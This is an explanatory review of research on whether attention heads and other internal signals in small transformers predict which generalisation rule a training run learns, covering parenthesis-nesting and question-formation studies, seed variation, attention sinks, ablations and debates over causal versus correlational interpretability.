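| Absent | 41 | 48 | 89 |
| Total | 128 | 52 | 180 |

The detector's precision should be compared with the base rate, because 128 of the 180 models (71%) nest. Predicting nesting for every model would therefore be 71% accurate, while the detector is 75% accurate, classifying 135 models correctly. The detector's F1 score is slightly worse, at 0.79 compared with 0.83 for always predicting nesting.

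The detector is better for judging how confident a forecast should be. Finding a hierarchical head raises the chance that a model nests from 71% to 96%, while finding none lowers it to 46%. Across the 180 models, the detector provides about 0.24 bits of information about the rule, but the settings would also have provided some of that information.

The 41 nesting models without a hierarchical head are consistent with Wen and colleagues' proof that a transformer can process nested brackets using uniform attention. The absence of such a head is therefore much weaker evidence than its presence.

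Classifying heads by their attention on the unfamiliar test strings did not improve the detector. It gave a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.53. For this detector, attention on familiar strings was a better predictor of behaviour on the test strings.

The settings also affect which models develop these heads. The table gives Li and colleagues' breakdown for the two main types, classified by their attention on the test strings. Each entry is the number of models, out of 30 in each group, with at least one head of that type.

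| Weight decay | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| 0.001 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| 0.01 | 18 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Heavy weight decay makes three-layer models likely to count and leaves almost all of them without a hierarchical head. Two-layer models usually nest, and more than half have a hierarchical head. The settings could therefore explain some of the association between hierarchical heads and nesting by influencing both, as with the configuration marker in the worked example.

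The type of head also varies with the settings. Without weight decay, most heads in the table are violation detectors. In two-layer models with weight decay, most are sign-matching heads.

### Attention compared with the settings

The revised study compares three predictors of the rule. The configuration baseline is a logistic regression on the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay. The second predictor uses the hierarchical head, and the third uses 15 generic attention statistics. The table gives their AUROCs, first on random splits and then on splits that hold out all the models with one combination of layers and weight decay.

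| Predictor | Random splits | Layers and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Generic attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

On random splits, the settings clearly predict the rule better than either attention signal does. The settings are the better choice for a developer who repeats a familiar configuration and can use only one source of information.

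(The head's 0.85 does not come from the same tally as the detector's precision and recall. A yes-or-no signal with a recall of 0.68 cannot have an AUROC above 0.84 even with no false alarms, and the counts above give 0.80.)

Holding out a combination of layers and weight decay lowered the baseline to 0.54. The design made a score close to 0.5 inevitable, because only the number of heads per layer still varied among the 30 models in each held-out group, and that setting had no detectable effect on the rule.

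The scores of 0.73 and 0.75 in that column are evidence that attention carries information about how individual runs turned out. An attention signal that only reflected the number of layers and the weight decay would score 0.5.

For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC has a simple relationship to how often the signal appears:

AUROC = ½ + ½ (rate among nesting models − rate among counting models)

A score of 0.73 means that the two rates differ by 46 percentage points. For example, a hierarchical head might appear in 56% of the nesting models and 10% of the counting models in the same group.

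The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 suggests that some of the head's success on random splits came from the settings. In a random split, many of the model pairs that AUROC compares come from different configurations. Ranking a typical two-layer model above a heavily regularised three-layer model then raises the head's score, although the settings alone could have produced that ranking. In a held-out group, every pair has the same number of layers and the same weight decay, and the head's margin over chance is about two thirds of what it was on random splits.

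The held-out scores cannot cover every group, because AUROC needs at least one model of each kind. All the one-layer models with weight decay follow the counting rule, and all the two-layer models with the highest weight decay follow the nesting rule. AUROC can therefore be calculated for at most six of the nine combinations of layers and weight decay, the ones where a forecaster most needs help.

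### The named head and the generic statistics

The generic statistics did better than the hierarchical head in both tests, by 0.03 on random splits and 0.02 on held-out groups. These differences are too small to show that the statistics are really better. With 15 nesting and 15 counting models, an AUROC near 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.09, and even an average over several groups would be uncertain by more than 0.02.

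Still, the comparison weakens the case for interpretation, because the generic statistics don't measure nesting depth. The revised study describes the hierarchical head as one example of a broader predictive signal in the models' attention.

An investigator with a single model could use the named head without training any others, an advantage that the AUROCs don't measure. This is possible because the theory behind the head specifies in advance that attention that tracks nesting depth should go with nesting. The generic statistics require many models whose rule is already known, because the algorithm has to learn which combinations of numbers indicate nesting.

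That advantage has not yet been put to a demanding test. Li and colleagues defined and evaluated the head types and the 80% standard using the same population of classifiers. An independent test would apply the definitions unchanged to newly trained parenthesis classifiers, preferably ones with different settings.

### Comparisons within a setting

In the July 2025 version, Li and colleagues also compared the rejection rates of models with and without a hierarchical head more directly, by grouping models with the same number of layers (two or three) and the same weight decay. There were six groups of 30 models. Rejection rates varied widely in every group except the two-layer models with the highest weight decay, which all nested.

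In each of the other five combinations, the median rejection rate among models without a hierarchical head was no higher than the 25th percentile among models with one. In some combinations, the two groups hardly overlapped. If heads were unrelated to behaviour, all five medians would differ in the expected direction only about 1 time in 32.

To test the differences, Li and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than values in another. (Its test statistic, divided by the number of possible pairs, is the chance that a randomly chosen model with a head has the higher rejection rate, so it measures much the same thing as AUROC.) They report significant differences for four sets of models:

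- two- and three-layer models with any weight decay above zero
- all two-layer models
- all three-layer models
- three-layer models with a weight decay of 0.001

Only the last of these keeps both the number of layers and the weight decay fixed. The other three combine models with different settings, so part of the difference could come from the settings. Among three-layer models, for instance, weight decay reduces both nesting and the number of models with hierarchical heads.

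The other combinations showed no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the heads are unrelated to the rejection rate, because 30 models can be too few to detect a real difference. For example, when the classification used the test strings, only one of the 30 three-layer models with the highest weight decay had a head. Even if that model had the highest rejection rate of all 30, the two-sided p-value would be 2/30, or about 0.067, which is above the usual 0.05 limit.

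The consistent direction in five combinations and the held-out AUROCs are better evidence than the single significant test. They use the same models, so they do not independently confirm each other, but both compare models that share the settings that matter. Such clear results in both would be surprising if attention only reflected the number of layers and the weight decay.

### How much attention adds

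The study supports the claim that attention adds information to the settings, but it reports no scores for a predictor that uses both, so it does not measure how much combining them would improve predictions. On random splits, the baseline's AUROC is already 0.95, so a combined predictor could improve on it by at most 0.05.

The incremental value also depends on how evenly the models in a group divide between the two rules, so it can't be calculated from the held-out AUROC of 0.73 alone. Suppose again that a hierarchical head appears in 56% of nesting models and 10% of counting models, which gives an AUROC of 0.73 however the group divides. If half the models in the group nest, knowing whether a model has such a head provides about 0.19 bits of information. If 90% of them nest, it provides only 0.06 bits, because the settings have already removed most of the uncertainty.

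Attention patterns probably add most to predictions based on settings for three-layer models, whose behaviour varies most between runs. They probably add little or nothing for one-layer models with weight decay, which all use the counting rule. A single average across all models would hide this difference. A forecaster could reasonably check the settings first and examine attention only if earlier runs with those settings had learned different rules.

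In this task, though, testing the models directly on a few improperly nested strings would be easier than predicting their behaviour from attention patterns or training settings. Li and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept for cases where unusual inputs are harder to anticipate, and acknowledge that individual heads may matter less in larger models.

### From the first claim to the fuller test

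The idea that attention could predict which rule these models follow predates the main study. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, a workshop paper on the same kind of task, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) reported that they could predict a small transformer's out-of-distribution behaviour by observing its attention. They presented this as a challenge to the view that only interventions can explain what a model does.

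The July 2025 version made the stronger claim that "attention patterns add predictive value even if a model's hyperparameter settings are known" (hyperparameters are settings such as depth and weight decay). It supported this by comparing models with the same number of layers and the same weight decay, and those with these attention heads followed the nesting rule more often. It included no baseline that predicted a model's rule from its settings alone, so readers could not tell how accurate such predictions would have been.

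The paper also argued that controlling for the settings may understate the importance of the heads, because some settings may produce more nesting by helping such heads develop. This could be how models learn to nest, but it doesn't make attention more useful to a forecaster, who already knows the settings and can allow for their effect without knowing how it comes about.

The revision keeps the claim about added value and tests it more fully. It reports the detector's precision and recall, adds the configuration baseline and generic statistics, and scores all predictors on models not used to fit them. It also extends the work to 79 models that turn English statements into questions, and renames the first version's "negative-depth detectors" as violation-detecting heads.

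The added held-out scores strengthen the evidence that attention reveals something about individual runs. But the revision also makes the claim more modest. It shows that the settings predict behaviour better for familiar configurations, which readers couldn't tell from the first version, and that the hierarchical head does no better than generic statistics.

Building the missing predictor, which would combine attention patterns with training settings, would not require training new models. Li and colleagues released the weights of all 270 models at five points in training, along with their data and code. Anyone could use these to measure how much attention patterns improve predictions made from the settings alone.

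## Models that share an architecture and differ in seed or data

In the parenthesis study, the training settings predicted so much of the models' behaviour that it is hard to tell how much attention patterns added to the prediction. Comparing models trained with identical settings avoids this difficulty, because an attention signal that ranks those models better than chance must contain information about the individual runs.

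### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. Each model has six layers of eight heads and about 19 million parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest parenthesis classifier has. It takes a statement followed by a marker indicating that the output should be a question, which it generates one word at a time.

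English speakers form such a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. When a statement has two auxiliaries, a model could follow a linear rule, which moves the first one, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the one in the main clause. The hierarchical rule is correct in English.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
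| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The training questions all resemble the first example, where the rules agree, and all 79 models learned to form them perfectly. The out-of-distribution test uses statements like the second example. A model's accuracy on this test is the average probability it gives to the main auxiliary as the first word of the question.

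Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the main auxiliary when the model is about to start the question. They counted a head in the first three layers if it gave that word more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80% of familiar statements. Of the 79 models, 59 have at least one such head.

This definition also admits a head that simply finds the first auxiliary, because the main auxiliary always comes first in familiar statements. Such a head would clearly be useful in a model that follows the linear rule. In the parenthesis task, there is no clear reason for a model that only counts brackets to separate positions by nesting depth. As expected, false alarms are more common here than in the parenthesis task.

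### What the base rate does to the detector

Li and colleagues predicted that every model with the head would follow the hierarchical rule. They counted a model as hierarchical if its out-of-distribution accuracy was above 0.5, and reported a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Since 59 models had the head, a precision of 0.76 means 45 correct predictions and 14 false alarms. A recall of 0.85 then means there are 53 hierarchical models in all.

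| Head attending to the main auxiliary | Hierarchical | Not hierarchical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Absent | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 53 | 26 | 79 |

The detector's F1 score of 0.80 is no evidence that the head helps, because predicting the hierarchical rule for every model would give the same F1, with a precision of 53/79 (0.67) and a recall of 1.

F1 does not directly count correct identifications of non-hierarchical models, which is where the detector does better than the constant prediction. The detector classifies 57 models correctly, compared with 53 for the constant prediction. Finding the head raises the chance that a model is hierarchical from 67% to 76%, and not finding it lowers the chance to 40%. By these counts, the head provides about 0.08 bits of information about the rule. That is a third of what the hierarchical heads provided in the parenthesis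 models, but in those models, unlike these, the settings could have supplied part of the information.

AUROC accounts for the base rate, and the head scored 0.76 in a cross-validated test. If the models divide roughly as they do in the table, the standard error is about 0.05, so the score is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Li and colleagues calculated it for predicting whether a model belongs to a cluster whose judgements are mostly hierarchical, which is slightly different from predicting whether its accuracy is above 0.5. For the accuracy target, the AUROC calculated from the counts in the table is only 0.66.

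The Mann-Whitney test doesn't use the cutoff. If the head were unrelated to accuracy, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would arise about 7 times in 1,000 (p = 0.0069). Li and colleagues also varied the definition of the head, changing the required attention from 0.025 to 0.40 and the required share of statements from 50% to 100%. Under every definition, models with the head had higher average accuracy, and the difference was usually significant.

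The 15 generic attention statistics used in the parenthesis study, measured just before the question begins, had an AUROC of 0.72. The named head did slightly better this time, but the gap of 0.04 is smaller than the standard error. Li and colleagues also did not compare attention with a simpler signal, such as the model's confidence on familiar statements, which might predict behaviour equally well even when the configuration is held constant. Still, this is the most direct evidence in their study that attention adds predictive information beyond the settings, even though disabling the heads barely changes the models' behaviour.

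### When the seed decides the behaviour

Attention patterns can add little to a prediction where every seed leads to the same behaviour, as happens with many kinds of input. The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained in 2019 are the classic example of seeds producing different behaviour, but on in-distribution sentence pairs, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 copies answered correctly on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and incorrectly on 526.

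The copies behaved fairly consistently in five of the out-of-distribution test's six categories, so a forecaster who knew the results of a few earlier runs would have gained little from internal signals there. In the sixth category, the second sentence of each pair rearranges words from the first without following from it, and accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across the copies.

Internal signals other than attention might also help with the sixth. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that, among these 100 models, the copies that handled rearranged words relatively well and the copies that failed occupy separate basins. These are regions of parameter space where the training loss is low, divided by a region where it is higher. Sorting the models by basin gave essentially the same two groups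 as sorting them by accuracy. An investigator can use this signal without examining attention, but needs other runs whose behaviour is already known.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used the same question-formation task to investigate when the seed matters. They trained models with 50 seeds on each of several training sets. Besides questions, most of these sets included statements for the model to copy word for word. Some statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", and others had the extra clause at the end.

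Every model was perfect on familiar questions, regardless of its training set. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the training data had no interrupted statements. Most seeds learned it when all the copied statements were interrupted. Mixtures gave less predictable results. When 10% of the copied statements had their extra clause at the end, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule and others on the linear one. Runs whose accuracy was stable late in training always ended near 0% or 100%.

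The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When the interrupted statements were built from fewer than five structures, models memorised the structures without learning a general rule. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Between about five and 20, accuracy fluctuated during training and the outcome depended on the seed. A forecaster who knows the training data can therefore tell in advance whether attention is worth examining.

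These swings also limit what any internal signal can predict. If a model's accuracy goes from high to low within a few thousand training steps, its attention at one checkpoint may not predict its behaviour at the next. Li and colleagues measured attention and behaviour at the same point, after 300,000 steps. They describe their 79 models as differing "essentially only in random seed", and their result depends on this. Qin and colleagues found that the training mix strongly affects the outcome, so even a modest difference in data between the models could influence their behaviour, which a constant configuration is supposed to prevent.

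### How much attention varies between seeds

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how similar attention is across runs of the same configuration. They trained GPT-style language models in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for most and five for the largest, which had 124 million parameters. The third head in one model may have the same function as the seventh in another, so they compared each head with every head in the same layer of another run and kept the best match. They scored similarity by the cosine between the two sets of attention weights, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns that never overlap, and averaged the scores over prompts and runs.

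In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models generally, heads in the middle layers varied most. Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of that fall may come from the measure, because the first token can attend only to itself in every model, and this guaranteed match counts for more in a short prompt.

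Training settings affect how much attention patterns vary between runs, as well as what the patterns look like. Switching from the Adam optimiser to AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the main update, made attention heads in the deeper models much more alike across seeds while barely changing how well the models predicted text. An attention signal might therefore distinguish runs trained with one optimiser but be nearly the same across runs trained with another.

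Greater variation in attention doesn't guarantee better prediction of behaviour. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was much more similar across seeds than the heads that add to it. Some differences in attention therefore seem to have little effect on what later layers receive. In later layers, however, removing a head that was less stable across seeds tended to harm text prediction more, although the correlations were small and noisy.

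The position of a head varies more between models than whether the head exists at all. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in the Pythia family of language models. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps across seeds and even across models, but in different places. A predictor built on "layer 3, head 5" would therefore fail on the next seed. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether a model has any head of the right kind.

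### Attention on sets

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, studied a simpler case in which they knew which parts of the input mattered. Each input was an unordered set of 250 items, such as images of handwritten digits, and the network had to assign one label to each set. In the basic task, a set was positive if it contained at least one "3". In the AND task, it had to contain both a "3" and a "9", and in the XOR task, a "3" or a "9" but not both. The network averaged the items, weighted by attention, before classifying the set.

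Haab and colleagues used tasks built from digits, random points and measurements of proteins in tumour cells. For each task, they chose the five configurations with the highest accuracy and trained each one 100 times with different seeds. They used AUROC to measure how well the attention weights separated important items from unimportant ones, and called a configuration bad if at least 10% of its runs scored below 0.65.

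| Data | Task | Average AUROC of attention | Bad configurations | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | Basic | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| Random points | AND | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Random points | XOR | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 0.65 |
| Digits | Basic | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | −0.03 |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | −0.01 |
| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 0.12 |
| Tumour cells | Basic | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
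| Tumour cells | AND | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0.07 |
| Tumour cells | XOR | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 0.04 |

Of the 45 configurations, 22 were bad, although all had been selected for accuracy. In seven of the nine tasks, a run's accuracy barely predicted the quality of its attention. On the basic task with random points, every run was 100% accurate on the validation data, yet attention picked out the important items in some runs and did no better than chance in others. Even among the most accurate tenth of runs from one configuration, the AUROC of attention could differ by up to 0.83.

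Attention here contains information about the run that neither the settings nor the accuracy provides. Haab and colleagues did not test whether runs with better attention behave differently on unusual sets, so it is unclear whether this information helps predict behaviour. Two networks that both classify every familiar set correctly may or may not differ in how they classify sets with only one important item.

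Combining the attention of 20 models can make it less misleading. For the AND task with random points, this reduced the share of bad results from 69.3% to 32.0% when the models had the same configuration, and to 15.3% when they had different ones. Combining models makes sense for finding which items matter in the data, but not for forecasting how runs will differ, because it averages out the differences between them.

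### Models trained on different tables

Training data is part of a model's configuration, so comparisons between models trained on different data are less controlled than comparisons between models that differ only in seed. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 52 transformers with the same architecture and training schedule, each trained on a different table of data. These models receive labelled rows from a new table and predict the labels of further rows. Their attention indicates which labelled rows they use.

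Shaheen and colleagues ran every model on two tables that none had trained on. For each pair of models, they calculated how similarly the two ranked the labelled rows by attention, then averaged over the 12 layers. Pairs that were more accurate on a separate set of benchmarks tended to have more similar attention (rank correlation 0.537). Similarity averaged 0.504 between two models from the top quarter by performance, 0.341 between a top-quarter and a bottom-quarter model, and 0.290 between two from the bottom quarter. The gap was much wider in the second-to-last layer, where similarity averaged 0.617 between two top-quarter models and 0.073 between two bottom-quarter models.

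This suggests that one could forecast a new model's performance, without knowing what good attention looks like, by comparing its attention with that of models already known to perform well. Shaheen and colleagues did not test this. Their 2,652 comparisons come from only 52 models, each compared with the other 51, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 2,652 independent comparisons.

The training table may explain much of the relationship between attention similarity and performance. In a larger group of 88 models, Shaheen and colleagues predicted average performance from simple properties of each table and the final training losses. These accounted for about two thirds of the variation (R² = 0.67), and the number of columns was by far the most useful predictor. Tables with many columns could produce both better models and more similar attention. Separating the table's effect from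 that of attention would require several seeds per table, or at least a test of whether attention similarity improves on a forecast based on the number of columns.

### Heavy attention to the first token

Some attention patterns are so widespread that we can learn little about any particular run from them. In most language models, many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that 77% of heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in Llama 3 8B give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. Even with random tokens as input, the figure for Llama 3 was 91%. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports the same tendency in every head of the two layers examined in a recent model.

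The architecture explains much of why attention sinks form. Softmax weights have to sum to one, so a head must still attend to something when no token is relevant. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) emphasises that in a model that reads from left to right, the first token is the only one that every position can see. Gu and colleagues found that this token's value vector is unusually small in Llama 3, so attending to it adds little to a head's output. When they replaced softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one, no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters.

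Other training choices also affect sinks. In Gu and colleagues' small models, the share of heads with a sink was 15% without weight decay and 41% with a weight decay of 0.5. It fell to almost zero at 5.0, a setting so extreme that the models predicted text badly. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that if every training text begins with a special start marker, the sink forms on that marker and disappears when the marker is left out of the input. If training includes no marker, a slightly weaker sink forms on the first token.

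Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, removed nearly all the attention sink from models of about a million parameters by changing only the training objective. They also cite a 15-billion-parameter model in which a gate, a component that lets a head output nothing, reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gate did not do this in their own tiny models, so its effect may depend on scale.

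Attention to the first token likely reflects mainly the architecture, weight decay, start marker and objective, all of which a forecaster knows before training begins, so it probably helps little in telling apart two seeds of the same model.

Heavy attention to the first token can hide differences between heads that would help predict behaviour. Suppose heads from two runs spread their attention over three tokens as (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.80, 0.05, 0.15). Their cosine similarity is 0.98 because the first token dominates the comparison. Removing that token and rescaling the remaining weights gives (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and the similarity drops to 0.60.

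## Attention patterns that predict a behaviour without causing it

An attention pattern can distinguish runs with identical settings and predict their behaviour without helping to cause it. Li and colleagues tested for this by altering attention in their trained models and measuring whether the behaviour changed. Removing the pattern associated with the nesting rule made some parenthesis models follow that rule more closely.

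### Ablations across the parenthesis models

The study used two kinds of ablation. Uniform ablation makes a head give equal weight to every token it can attend to. Mean ablation fixes the head's attention weights, for every input, at their average over the test strings. The researchers applied each kind to all of a model's heads at once and, separately, to one head at a time.

For their main results, they flattened every head at once to treat all models alike. Flattening only the hierarchical heads would have changed one head in some models, several in others and none in the rest.

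On the test strings, violation-detecting heads attend to positions with negative depth, and sign-matching heads attend to the other positions. Models with either type are more likely to nest, but ablation lowered the rejection rate in models with violation-detecting heads and raised it in models with sign-matching heads. Mean ablation gave the same result, and so did single-head ablation, with smaller effects.

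A made-up example shows how this could happen. In "())()(", two of the six positions have negative depth. Suppose those two have a value of −1, which favours rejection, and the other four have a value of 1, which favours acceptance.

| Attention | Weight on each negative-depth position | Weight on each other position | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation-detecting | 0.35 | 0.075 | −0.40 |
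| Uniform | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| Sign-matching | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

Flattening moves the violation-detecting head's output towards acceptance, from −0.40 to 0.33, and the sign-matching head's output towards rejection, from 0.76 to 0.33.

A higher rejection rate doesn't always mean that a model follows the nesting rule better. The rule rejects every test string, so an ablation that made the model more likely to reject any string would look like an improvement. A large shift of this kind would also make the model reject properly nested strings, but accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed. A small shift could still affect borderline test strings.

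The opposite effects also depend on classifying heads by their attention on the test strings. A forecaster has to classify them by their attention on familiar strings, and with heads classified that way, ablating either type tended to lower the rejection rate. This may be because a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings become violation detectors on the test strings. The evidence that heads can suppress the rule they predict is therefore weaker for the detector a forecaster would use.

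### Familiar data and new data

Uniform ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings. The two effects had a correlation of just 0.24 across models, so the effect of ablation on familiar strings predicts little about its effect on the test strings.

Li and colleagues suggest that models contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the ablation on familiar data but become unreliable on other data. A simpler explanation is also possible, because familiar strings require only comparing the numbers of opening and closing symbols, and a uniform average over the string already contains that information. In either case, an ablation that has little effect on familiar data is weak evidence that a head is unimportant.

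The researchers also ablated the heads that attend to the main auxiliary in the 59 question-formation models that have them. Mean ablation changed accuracy on the out-of-distribution questions by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.9. Uniform ablation changed it by −0.7 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 0.4. All 59 models still formed familiar questions perfectly.

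Other heads might take over when these are disabled, so the result doesn't prove that these heads do nothing. But 76% of models with the heads follow the hierarchical rule, compared with 40% of models without them, and an average effect this small can't account for that difference. This is the clearer case of prediction without causation, because the researchers identified the heads from familiar statements alone. There was no sign of suppression here, and Li and colleagues describe their parenthesis result as "a proof of existence" rather than a general finding.

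### How a by-product can predict

An attention pattern can predict a behaviour it doesn't produce if the two share a cause. That cause may be a training setting, such as weight decay in the two-layer parenthesis models, but a forecaster already knows the settings.

An attention pattern can improve on predictions made from the training settings only if it reflects something that differs between runs with the same settings. For example, some runs might learn to compute nesting depth in an early layer while others don't. In the runs that do, a later head's attention may come to follow depth, while the feed-forward networks use the same information to reject strings. The table shows 200 imaginary runs with identical settings.

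| Run | Nest, with the head | Nest, without the head |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks depth | 68 of 80 | 19 of 20 |
| Does not track depth | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| All | 70 of 90 | 37 of 110 |

Overall, the nesting rate is 78% among models with the head and 34% among those without it, so the head is a useful predictor of nesting. But among models that track depth, the rate is 85% with the head and 95% without it. If the head causes that difference, removing it from the 80 depth-tracking models that have it would raise the number that nest from 68 to 76.

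Li and colleagues conjecture that the real sign-matching heads may be side effects of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The familiar string "()))" ends below zero, so a sign-matching head attends to the two positions that break the rule, which could help the model reject it. In a test string, which ends at zero, the same head attends to the positions that do not break the rule. The researchers reject a third possibility, that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay tends to remove such leftovers but makes these heads more common.

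A by-product predicts behaviour reliably only while it remains connected to the common cause. Suppose a developer in the imaginary example wants the head and adds a training penalty that produces it in all 200 runs. If nothing else changes, 85 of the depth-tracking runs and 20 of the others will nest, which is 53% of the total, but a forecaster relying on the old association would expect 78%. Choosing models that developed the head without such a penalty would be safer, because the association would still hold among ordinary runs.

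Sign-matching heads may also stop predicting nesting when the architecture or the data change, since models might then learn to nest without developing them. They stop predicting it as soon as someone edits a trained model. Removing the heads to stop a model from nesting could make it nest more.

### Prediction as an aim in itself

Li and colleagues defend their approach as a form of instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools for predicting what we observe. Realists, by contrast, hold that a successful theory's concepts refer to real things. An instrumentalist can describe a network as "hierarchical" without finding a hierarchical mechanism in it, as long as the description predicts what the network does.

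They also draw on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Ablation tests the parts, but attention patterns may indicate the procedure even if the heads that show them don't help carry it out.

They point out that other sciences often rely on correlations. Geneticists, for example, have linked red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers. Experiments can mislead too. Editing genes with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. Cells with a defective p53 response are more likely to survive the procedure, so researchers may unknowingly study an unusual set of cells.

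If an attention pattern ranks new models correctly, the forecast is just as good whether or not the pattern causes the behaviour. This is a good defence of using attention patterns for forecasting, but it is less helpful for deciding when to stop trusting them, which is the main concern of those who want causal evidence.

### The demand for causal evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out the opposing case using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. The lowest rung asks whether two things occur together, the next asks what happens if we change one of them, and the highest asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung can't by itself answer questions on a higher one. The paper places inspecting attention weights on the lowest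 rung and ablation on the middle one.

Suppose the activity in one layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence that an observer can read the refusal from that layer. The prediction doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal, because an earlier layer could be causing both the activity and the refusal.

They also reply to researchers who would judge interpretability by its success on practical tasks. In their view, such success supports wider conclusions only if it rules out alternative explanations that would do equally well on the task but fail elsewhere. They cite probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors) that stopped working when the data changed. They argue that investigators can use causal analysis to learn which assumptions to check and what kind of failure to expect.

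The objection applies strongly to using hierarchical heads to forecast the behaviour of very different models. It applies less to Li and colleagues' results, which concern an association and include tests on models not used to fit the predictors. Causal findings also transfer poorly to new data, as the correlation of 0.24 between ablation effects shows. Joshi and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend studying the conditions under which a causal effect transfers. They leave to future work whether their framework can identify failures in advance.

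Other critics focus more on whether a claim can be proved wrong. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and urged researchers to turn intuitions into hypotheses that a test could refute. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

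Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to "doctor" might represent either the profession or the gender. Both interpretations fit all the training sentences, so they can only be distinguished by new sentences for which they make different predictions. Similarly, the two rules in the parenthesis study agree on all the training strings.

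In a table of common methods, Lee and colleagues mark attention as failing all three standards. That is fair for a heatmap presented without any prediction, but too harsh for the claim that models with a hierarchical head usually nest. That claim could have been false, and it made successful predictions about held-out models. Lee and colleagues also criticise current causal methods, because changing a supposed feature often affects several behaviours, its effect varies between similar inputs, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour.

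### Predicting errors from causal variables

The best experimental support for using causal features comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks:

- naming the person mentioned only once in a short story
- judging whether a price falls within a range
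- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- following an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of the Harry Potter books

For each task, the researchers started from a simple description of how the model solves it. In the names task, the model has to work out a variable, which is whether the person mentioned once came first or second in the opening list. The researchers then located this variable in the residual stream by finding a set of directions where swapping its value between prompts changed the answer as the description implied.

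Their first method, counterfactual simulation, transplants the variable from a test prompt into prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If h is the vector at the chosen position and P projects a vector onto the variable's directions, the transplant is

h_new = h_known − P h_known + P h_test

Suppose the test prompt lists Ben and Anna and says that Ben gave someone a book, and the model answers "Anna". The variable should have the value "second". The researchers transplant it into a prompt that lists Carl and Dora, where the correct answer is Carl. If the model computed the variable properly, its answer to this prompt should change to Dora. They repeat this with several known prompts, and the score is the share of transplants that succeed. A low score suggests that the original answer did not come from the usual procedure and may be wrong.

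Value probing takes less compute because it needs no transplants at test time. It trains a classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value, "first" or "second", from the directions already found. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely value, so an ambiguous internal vector gets a low score, which counts as a warning.

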